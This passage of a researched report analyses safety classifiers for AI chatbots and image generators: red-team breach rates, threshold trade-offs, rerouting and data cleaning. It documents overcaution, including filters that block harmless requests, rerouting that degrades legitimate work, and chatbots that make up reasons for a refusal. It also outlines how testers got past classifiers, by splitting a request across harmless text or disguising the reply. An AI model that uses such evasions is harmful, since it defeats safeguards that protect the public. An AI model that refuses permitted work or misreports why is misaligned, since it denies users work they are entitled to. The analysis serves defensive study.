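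A software error caused one report that at first looked like a complete success. The output classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but the surrounding system did not act in time, so participants could still receive a short stretch of text after the flag.

The early version was also much too strict for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which increased refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. In an automated test, a chatbot with this version refused more than 95% of attacks, including new ones, compared with 14% without it. But the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the early version, and the small increase in refusals was measured on the later one, so neither result shows that one system could both withstand that testing and add so few refusals.

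### Breaches found in later versions

In a harder test, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the classifiers to refuse about 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chatbot traffic, a realistic level for a product. They then asked people to find attacks that worked on eight weapons-related questions. This time people found four attacks that worked on all eight, producing answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. These attacks took an average of 27 hours to find.

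The successful attacks were of two kinds. Some spread a forbidden request across harmless-looking parts of a longer text, so the prompt classifier missed it. Others made the chatbot disguise its reply so that the reply classifier could not detect the forbidden content without the prompt. As with the mushroom photo and its caption, each part could look acceptable on its own.

Anthropic replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange" classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. In the next test, it used this classifier without a separate reply classifier. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, so Anthropic built a cheaper two-stage version. A small classifier examines all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one, which decides what to refuse.

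| System | Attack attempts | Serious breaches | Attempts per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

A serious breach is an attack that got more than five of the eight questions answered in at least half the detail. The exchange classifier had about half as many serious breaches per attempt as the older design. This is weak evidence of an improvement because there were so few breaches. If the two systems were equally strong, a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would occur by chance about one time in four.

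Another measure of resistance is how long an attack takes to find. The only attack that worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four such attacks on the older system. Serious breaches of the two-stage version took an average of 33 hours. No paid participant found an attack on that version that gave full answers to all eight questions, but other experts found universal attacks using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

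The final version adds a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity while it writes. The chatbot has already computed those numbers, so using them costs almost nothing. In its simplest form, the probe's score is:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of internal numbers at one point in the text, *w* and *b* are values the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a probability. During training, the developers average the results over a stretch of text before this conversion, so one unusual word doesn't make a whole reply look harmful. The probe screens all traffic, and a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier makes the final decision.

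This version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a trial that didn't affect users, and it used about one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, it had the fewest breaches per attempt and went the longest before its first breach.

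Better classifiers therefore reduced attacks, refusals and cost together, which supports the engineering view. A universal attack on the final system may still exist. Finding none in 1,700 hours is consistent with testers finding such attacks at a steady rate of about one every 570 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. It is also consistent with the proofs that some filters must fail on some input.

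Attacks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Someone who needs reliable technical instructions would have trouble using answers that are wrong so often. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

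### From weapons to broader rules

Both Anthropic studies concern a narrow subject, and several of the conditions that helped there don't hold for the rest of content moderation. Some of the techniques should still transfer. A company can write rules for another subject and generate examples from them, and it can judge prompts and replies together on any subject. Sharma and colleagues changed their rules between their two tests.

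The measure of success is harder to transfer to other kinds of harm. Making a weapon takes many correct and detailed answers, so a defence can be useful even if it sometimes fails. Participants in the first test got some harmful information, up to six full answers out of ten, and Anthropic could still reasonably call the defence effective. But a single picture is enough to humiliate a classmate, so for that kind of harm a company has to count every image that gets through, and the absence of a universal attack would matter little.

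Caution also affects fewer users when a classifier covers a narrow subject. Few people ask a chatbot anything close to how to produce a chemical weapon, so a company can block many borderline requests without affecting most users. Far more people edit photographs of friends, write love scenes or ask about medicines, and a classifier that was equally cautious about these would block much more ordinary use.

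The content may also lack the facts needed to label it. In the outfit example, a language model that generated training data from the consent rule would produce identical requests with opposite labels. An attacker in this case can succeed with an ordinary request.

How well Anthropic's results carry over to another rule probably depends more on the rule's wording than on its subject. The same methods might work well for a ban on undressing any real person, with no exception for consent. They would work less well for a rule against degrading images, because people would first have to agree on enough examples to train a classifier.

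Young's results are consistent with this, since the guard models did worst on requests where the right decision depended on who was asking. But those models were small and freely available, and neither Anthropic study tested a broad policy, so none of these studies shows how a classifier trained as intensively as Anthropic's would perform on one.

Image generators have broader rules, but their safeguards still fail. In June 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British security company, got ChatGPT to produce sexual and violent images, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). They said they could still do so after OpenAI added safeguards, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026)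 reported in July that the weakness also affected Grok. The Guardian's hijab test in October got past Gemini's first refusal. These reports don't give a success rate, so they can't show whether image safeguards are getting harder to defeat.

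## Whether any threshold gives acceptable errors at scale

Attackers send only a small share of the requests a popular product receives, and most of the rest are acceptable. Because there are so many acceptable requests, a classifier that is rarely wrong can still block thousands of them a day.

### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 violates its policy. That makes 1,000 violating requests and 9,999,000 acceptable ones. A classifier with 96% recall, about what OpenAI reported for the combined filters on ChatGPT Images 2.0 in instant mode, would catch 960 violations and miss 40.

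| False positive rate | Violations caught | Acceptable requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 960 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.05% | 960 | about 5,000 | 16% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier gives the right verdict on 99% of all requests, yet 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. A filter that blocked nothing would be right 99.99% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier:

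precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In a test where half the items violate the policy, the classifier with the 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 99%. Its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for even half its flags to be correct on the service's traffic. The base rate used for that traffic is invented, and actual rates vary between products. If 1 in 100 requests violated the policy, a false positive rate of 0.05% would give a precision of 95%.

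Low precision may still be tolerable. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the service blocks one acceptable request in 2,000, so someone who sends 20 requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once every 100 days on average. But the mistakes don't fall evenly, and a toxicologist or a horror writer, who uses alarming words all day, may be blocked constantly. On a service this large, the 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals that Anthropic measured for its first practical Constitutional Classifiers would come to 38,000 a day.

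Long tasks give a classifier more chances to be wrong. Anthropic checks everything its recent Opus models read, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag. If each check has a 0.05% chance of a false positive and the checks are independent, a session with 100 checks has a 4.9% chance of at least one false positive, and a session with 1,000 has a 39% chance.

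### Moving the threshold

To see how many more violations a company misses when it raises the threshold, assume that the scores of acceptable and violating requests follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the classifier has a recall of 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. The same classifier would then give these results at four thresholds, from the lowest to the highest:

| False positive rate | Violations missed | Acceptable requests blocked | Precision |
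|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 40 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.05% | 216 | 5,000 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 360 | 1,000 | 39% |

Going from 1% to 0.05% spares about 95,000 acceptable requests but lets through another 176 violations, or one for every 540 requests spared. The next step lets through one more violation for every 28 requests spared. A company that could accept neither 100 missed violations nor 10,000 wrongful blocks a day would need a better classifier, because no threshold on this one would meet both limits.

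Obvious violations and plainly innocent requests mostly get scores far from the threshold, so moving it slightly doesn't affect them. The requests near it tend to have features of both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples from medicine. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. People with harmful aims make requests harder to classify by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

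Other requests score near the threshold because the deciding fact is missing, like the 100 in the outfit example that all scored 0.3. Moving the threshold from 0.29 to 0.31 would change how all 100 are classified.

### The cost of each error

Let *B* be the harm done by wrongly blocking an acceptable request, and *M* the harm done by missing a violation. If the classifier's score is a reliable probability, the total expected harm is lowest with this threshold:

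threshold = B / (B + M)

The threshold should be 0.5 if a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, and 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad. Of the four settings in the table above, a company should choose the one with a 0.01% false positive rate if a miss is 10 times as bad, 0.05% if it is 100 times as bad, and 1% if it is 1,000 times as bad.

For child abuse imagery, the harm from a miss, *M*, is very large, and few people have a legitimate reason to ask for anything close to it. A low threshold is therefore reasonable, although it will block some innocent family pictures. Blocking a medical illustration of a breast examination withholds health information, while the corresponding miss might allow a nude picture of an invented adult. With satire, a wrongful block suppresses political or religious comment, and a miss may humiliate somebody. The harms from the two kinds of error are closer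 in size in these cases, which supports a higher threshold, but people who disagree about the value of satire will also disagree about where to set it.

The harm from a false positive also depends on what the company does next. An innocent user loses little if the company refuses to generate one picture, but could be badly harmed if it reports them for child abuse. When fal tested OpenAI's CSAM classifier, its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags, so automatic reports could have wrongly accused people in up to 28 of every 100 cases. A company can block at a low score and require a person to confirm the flag before it reports anyone.

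### What users were told

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, compared companies' policies with users' accounts of being moderated. In late 2024 they collected 51 policy and help pages for 14 text and image tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They also searched Reddit forums about six of the tools for words such as "censor" and "filter", and kept 1,123 relevant posts. They analysed a random sample of 130 of these posts and their 3,839 comments, with at least two researchers coding each one.

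Users' examples showed all six tools blocking plainly malicious requests, and some users were glad of it. But many also described failures:

| Complaint | Tools affected, out of six |
|---|---|
| The filter ignored the context of a creative task | 6 |
| It blocked harmless requests | 5 |
| It treated similar requests differently | 5 |
| The explanation was unclear | 5 |
| The written rules were unclear | 3 |
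| Appeals worked badly | 3 |

Midjourney rejected one user's request for a picture of a kitchen because "cutting board" contains the word "cutting". Gemini refused to draw a mother and child but complied when the user left out the child. Other users had trouble with horror stories, historical and educational material, jokes and sarcasm.

Many users received only a general notice that they had broken the rules. When they asked a chatbot for the reason, it often couldn't give one or made one up. One user asked for pencil sketches of foxes and received only three of the four images, and ChatGPT couldn't explain why. None of the image tools that blocked particular words published a list of them.

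Only 5 of the 14 companies clearly described a way to appeal without going to court, and most of those processes covered account restrictions, not blocked prompts or pictures. When DreamStudio, an image generator, blurred a picture, it advised the user to try a different prompt. One user OpenAI banned over image requests waited five months to get the account back.

The study can't show how often any of this happens. People are more likely to post about a block than about an ordinary success, and Gao and colleagues had only the users' word that their requests were harmless. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, so newer filters may not make the same mistakes. But the lack of appeals matters for choosing a threshold, because a company that never hears about wrongful blocks will underestimate them. One user received so many unexplained warnings that they stopped using OpenAI's image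 generator. A false positive rate doesn't measure that loss, because someone who gives up sends no more requests.

### Responses milder than a block

Gao and colleagues recommend "soft moderation" instead of a refusal where a filter is likely to be wrong. For example, a system could hide the content behind a warning or change it.

Human review can correct some mistakes, but reviewers can only check so many flags. At a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, the service would have about 6,000 flags a day. If each took one minute, 13 reviewers working eight-hour days could handle them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the service would need about 210 reviewers. Review also delays the answer, exposes private requests to strangers, and doesn't show whether the person in a photograph consented.

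A warning is a minor inconvenience to an honest user and may make somebody reconsider, but it won't stop a determined attacker. It is also mild only if it has no further consequences. Some users in the Reddit discussions believed that each warning counted towards a ban under rules they couldn't see.

Another option is to give only the safe part of an answer, such as general advice about a painkiller overdose. Gao and colleagues cite research by Joel Wester and others, who found that unexplained refusals frustrated people most and that people were more satisfied when a chatbot completed a related task instead. An image generator might keep the scene but leave out the injury or nudity. This doesn't help if the forbidden part is the point of the picture, as it may be for an artist.

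### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic calls this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

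The company chose a low threshold on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers flag anyway, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
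|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Flag all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Flag, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but flag a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, though some fall within the margin |

Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A professional hired to test a company's defences may therefore lose access to Fable 5 without the classifier making an error, because the policy is to flag such work. That person wouldn't count towards the false positive rate.

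A milder response than blocking can also justify more flags. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, the best setting in the earlier table is a false positive rate of 0.05%, at which the service blocks 5,000 acceptable requests a day. Suppose rerouting prevents the same harm but is only a tenth as bad for an honest user as a block. A miss is then 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful flag, so the best setting rises to 1%, and the service reroutes 100,000 acceptable requests a day.

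### Published figures and later changes

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified flags and counts sessions instead of requests, so it isn't a false positive rate. If 1 in 10,000 sessions were malicious and 5% triggered a flag, at most 1 in 500 flagged sessions would be malicious, but Anthropic hasn't published the real proportion of malicious sessions.

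Fable 5 also had safeguards against its use in developing advanced AI, which were at first invisible to users. In a statement on 11 June, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that invisible safeguards could be narrower and produce "very few false positives". It called its decision to hide the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible. According to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it expected this to cause more false positives for a while, because visible safeguards are easier to work around. Users could report a mistaken flag through the product, or through an appeal form for requests sent by other software.

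On 12 June, Anthropic suspended the model after the US government imposed export controls. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Before restoring access on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked this method more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

At launch, the biology safeguards flagged almost every biology question. They became more lenient in August, after Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained it. These changes reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If the new classifier still caught everything the old one rightly caught, at least 85 of every 100 earlier flags in those tests were unnecessary. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally" respond to harmful and dual-use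 research, but gave no figure for recall. Questions about symptoms and test results now mostly reach Fable 5, while questions about virology and toxicology research still go to a weaker model.

Anthropic made a similar change for cybersecurity in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the updated safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because the company now allows people to use the model to find software flaws. Because this rule change accounts for some of the drop, the 60% figure doesn't measure how much the classifier itself improved. Both percentages are relative to an earlier version, and none of these announcements gives an absolute false positive rate.

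### The costs of rerouting

Rerouting can still make a product noticeably worse. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, but with looser safeguards and restricted access. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of difficult computing tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gap reflects tasks on which its earlier cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The test covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not cybersecurity. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the test had only 66 tasks and each score had a standard error of about two points.

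Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations also couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

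The weaker model may also be easier to misuse. paddo quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with rerouting was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the substitute models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. In one test against a strong automated attacker, the system rerouted 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the substitute, and none came through the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself. That comparison favours Fable, since the classifiers had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous, but rerouting can expose a less robust model to those requests.

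Anthropic accepts this because Opus can give an attacker less help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. That reasoning doesn't apply to a degrading picture of a classmate, because a much weaker image generator could make one good enough to cause the harm.

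## Whether the decision should be made outside the classifier

Lowering a threshold or sending requests to a weaker model still relies on a classifier to decide which requests are suspicious. A company can settle some questions earlier by limiting what its model can make or what its product offers. It can also ask users for facts that the content doesn't contain, or look at an account's activity over several weeks. Each measure avoids some judgments that classifiers make badly, but also has drawbacks for honest users.

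### Separating children from adult content in training data

Image generators can combine things they learned separately. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained generators on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none that showed both. The generators could still make pictures of blonde people in glasses. For the same reason, a generator trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM even if its developers removed all CSAM from the training data.

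Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, therefore asks developers of open-source models to make their best efforts to leave children out of any training data that contains adult sexual content. Companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI have publicly committed to the principles, according to The AI Conference's *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff*. McDowell writes that Runway, whose generator is not open-source, screens its training data to keep out sexual content involving either minors or adults.

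This measure responds to the missing-fact explanation, because if a generator can't make sexual pictures, its filters don't have to judge close cases of age. Developers still need classifiers to find the training pictures they want to remove, but they can set a very low threshold for removal, because discarding a harmless picture does much less damage than refusing an honest user.

### Whether partial cleaning works

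Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested what happens when developers remove images of children from the training data. They chose to remove children partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define, so unclear definitions are a problem for data filtering too. They tried more than 20 ways of detecting children, and the best found 94% of them. In a collection with 50 million images of children, that method would miss 3 million.

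The researchers couldn't lawfully test their models by trying to make CSAM, so they tried to make pictures of a child wearing glasses instead. They trained generators on cleaned and uncleaned versions of two public collections and asked people to judge the results. With a cleaned model, a user needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of producing such a picture. The children in these pictures looked about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 without cleaning.

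Extra attempts give an output filter more chances to catch somebody. But a filter is less reliable at telling a 15-year-old from an adult than at telling a 7-year-old from an adult, so cleaning may make some of the remaining pictures harder to classify. CSAM is more complex than a picture of a child in glasses, and Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the results for it could differ.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) examined unsafe pictures more generally, including violence, hate and sexual content. They trained the same generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, then had each version produce 10,000 pictures. Nine in ten prompts were attempts to get unsafe pictures.

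| Training data | Unsafe pictures generated |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 5% unsafe | 25.5% |
| 1.2% unsafe, the original share | 20.6% |
| Cleaned with one classifier | 16.6% |
| Cleaned with four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Cleaned with one classifier, plus a safety-trained text encoder | 9.6% |

The text encoder is the part of the generator that converts the prompt into numbers. Cleaning the original data with one classifier reduced unsafe output by about a fifth, and even the strictest cleaning left more than one picture in eight unsafe. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of pictures were unsafe regardless of how much unsafe material the training data contained. When the researchers trained the cleaned generator further on a small set of entirely safe photographs, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points.

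Cleaning therefore seems worth doing to reduce what the filters have to catch, though it doesn't replace them. The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 similarly left the filters less to catch by producing fewer violating images.

How much honest users lose is harder to measure. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality. Creţu and colleagues found few significant changes in an overall quality score, but they did find changes for particular subjects. Both cleaned models made mothers look older, and one was worse at drawing playgrounds. Losses like these can be too small to show up in an average over thousands of varied pictures and still matter to somebody illustrating a book about family life.

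Kale and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing, for example, 99.9% of the CSAM in a collection would stop a generator from learning to make it. American law prevents developers from testing this directly. Thorn therefore suggests checking separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can make adult sexual content, because a model that does both well may be able to combine them.

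### Limits on editing photographs of real people

A company can leave the generator as it is and restrict what the product does with it. On 14 January 2026, after Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The limit also applied to paying subscribers, according to DW. X said it would also stop users in places where such images are illegal from creating pictures of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). TechSpot (2026) reported that only paying subscribers could still create or edit images through the Grok account, and that people were already calling the new limit easy to bypass.

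Later tests suggest that the changes partly worked. By early February, Grok's public account on X was producing fewer sexualised images, according to the Irish Examiner. The chatbot still complied with most of the Reuters reporters' requests, though less often in their second round. Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions* notes that the drop could reflect an update or chance. With so few requests, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

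In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos made with Grok, including some of celebrities and a member of the US Congress, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Some users had got around the limits with indirect descriptions. At that point, Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence that the new safeguards worked.

These failures are stronger evidence of a problem with enforcement than with the rule. Grok still accepted photographs of people, so something in the system had to recognise each forbidden edit, and it often didn't. A product that doesn't accept photographs doesn't have to make that decision, but nobody can use it to restore a picture of their grandparents.

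A ban on sexualised edits of real people removes the need to know whether the person consented, but the system still has to determine whether the person is real. The woman in the Guardian's hijab test was AI-generated, but Gemini at first responded that it couldn't remove clothing or head coverings from photographs of real people without their consent, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). A company that adopts the ban also has to define "revealing", which brings back the disagreement over whether exposing a woman's hair counts.

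The ban also blocks lawful uses. A shop might want to show its new swimwear on hired models, or someone might want to change their own outfit in a holiday photo. Limiting the ban to countries where such pictures are illegal preserves some of these uses.

### Proof of consent and age

To keep those uses, a company needs evidence of consent. The outfit service could ask the person in the photo to approve the edit from their own account before making it. Or it could compare the photo with a live picture of the user and allow people to edit only photos of themselves.

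Suppose the service asks for approval on the same 100 requests as before. Of the 70 people who consented, 50 reply. Of the 30 users without consent, 2 fake a reply. These figures are invented.

| Rule | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 30 | 0 |
| Block all | 0 | 70 |
| Ask for approval | 2 | 20 |

Asking for approval is better than blocking everything, unless wrongly allowing an edit is more than 25 times as bad as wrongly blocking one. Asking can supply the fact that the classifier lacks, which no improvement to the classifier could have done.

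The check reduces privacy, including for people who never chose to use the service. The friend in the photo has to give the company contact details or proof of identity. The company also gets a record of who wanted to edit pictures of whom, which could be embarrassing or dangerous if it leaked. The 20 users whose friends didn't reply lose the feature even though they had permission.

Checking a user's age can determine whether a product may show them adult content, but it provides no information about the person in a picture. For example, a 40-year-old user can upload a photo of a 16-year-old.

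Age checks also make mistakes. With the error rates one algorithm had in NIST's test for alcohol sales, a service with 500,000 adult women and 500,000 adult men would wrongly turn away 94,000 adults. They could show identification instead, but the service would then have to check tens of thousands of documents and protect any copies it kept.

### Reviewing accounts over time

A company can learn something about a user's purpose without asking for documents by connecting that user's requests. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* advises developers to link every upload to a user and to send OpenAI the same identifier each time. To protect the user's privacy, the developer creates this identifier by hashing the email address or username, which turns it into a code. OpenAI can then trace abuse to one user with less risk of disrupting the developer's other customers. The guidance also suggests limiting how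 quickly people can send requests and watching for banned users who return.

The advantage of account review is that weak evidence adds up. Suppose a filter flags 30% of an abusive user's requests, 1% of an ordinary user's and 10% of a horror writer's. The company reviews any account with at least three flags in 20 requests. If the flags are independent, the results are:

| User | Average number of flags | Chance of a review |
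|---|---|---|
| Abusive user | 6 | 96% |
| Horror writer | 2 | 32% |
| Ordinary user | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The filter misses 70% of abusive requests, yet the company finds nearly all abusive users and rarely bothers ordinary ones. However, an abusive user's third flag comes on the tenth request on average, after seven others have gone through. That delay may be tolerable when a user is trying to assemble a long set of instructions, but seven degrading pictures of a classmate will already have caused harm.

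Human review and automatic bans would also heavily affect honest people who often write about violence or crime. Nearly a third of horror writers would have a stranger reading their work under human review, and an automatic ban would remove them. Runway permanently bans users for any violation of its rule against sexualising children, but its staff first review every flag by hand.

Like credentials, account history supplies some of the missing facts. It can't show whether the person in a new user's first photograph consented, and it fails if somebody spreads requests over accounts that the company can't link. It also doesn't settle disagreements about what counts as abuse. If a filter treats religious satire as abuse, a satirist's account will accumulate flags as steadily as a harasser's.

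### Evelyn Douek's systems view

So far, each measure has been judged by its effect on groups of requests instead of on a single picture. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that regulators should assess the moderation of online speech in much the same way. Moderation on this scale will always involve mistakes, so in her view the useful questions are how many mistakes are reasonable and which kinds are preferable.

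Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, criticises the common picture of moderation as a series of small court cases, in which a moderator applies a rule to a post and the user can appeal. Regulators who accept this picture keep asking for more appeals. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre", because the choices that matter most come before anyone judges a particular post. She wants regulators to keep reviewing how companies make those earlier choices.

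Pluralistic (2022) gives the example of a platform that removed an image of Captain America punching a Nazi because it depicted a Nazi. A successful appeal would restore that image, but the platform could go on removing similar ones.

Douek was writing about social media posts, and appeals are even less adequate for edited photographs. The user who asks for an edit can appeal if the company refuses, but the person in the photograph probably doesn't know about the request and has no decision to appeal.

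Some faults also can't be seen in single cases. OpenAI's CSAM classifier missed abusive images of Black people far more often than those of other groups, but someone reviewing one missed image couldn't have discovered this. Discovering it required results from a whole test set, broken down by race.

Two American states are asking courts to consider decisions of this kind. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok, alleging that its makers had misled consumers about safeguards against sexual images made without consent. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Oregon also considers offering Grok with inadequate safeguards unlawful in itself. Neither court has ruled on the allegations.

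*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a response in the Harvard Law Review's online forum, disputes how new Douek's approach is, since earlier scholars had already described moderation as a system. A more practical problem is that good overall results don't help a parent whom a company has wrongly reported over a family photograph. That parent needs someone to review the case, so a company needs individual appeals as well as regular checks on the whole system.

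Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. Douek's approach addresses the third explanation by drawing attention to who wrote the rule and how, but it doesn't determine what the rule should be.

### Models that anyone can download

Product limits, identity checks and account reviews all require a company that controls users' access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can run it on their own computer. Kale and colleagues write that content moderation isn't feasible in this setting. Users can disable the safety filters, and further training easily reverses the safeguards built into the model.

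Limits on training data are the exception, because they affect the model itself wherever it runs. But Creţu and colleagues conclude that removing children from the data gives no protection once people can train the model further. To test whether perfect cleaning would help, they used a generator older than a Pokémon character, so its training data couldn't have included it. None of their prompts produced the character. After they trained the generator further on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 attempts showed it wearing glasses. This is a serious problem for Safety by Design, which addresses its advice on separating training data specifically to developers of open models.

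Open models also seem to be getting less safe. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 models released between October 2022 and early 2026 on the same set of mostly hostile prompts. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points per year of release.

Some controls remain possible. Safety by Design recommends that websites distributing models assess them and remove those made to produce CSAM, although removal doesn't affect copies already downloaded. Researchers have also tried invisibly altering photographs so that editing software fails on them. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a web summary by Kale and colleagues, notes that simple attacks can defeat this protection.

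Because open models exist, no company can make abusive pictures unavailable by controlling its own product, but such controls may still reduce how many people make them. People could already download image generators in 2022, but sexualised images flooded X only after users could edit a stranger's photo there with a single click. Many of those users would probably not have installed their own model to do the same thing.
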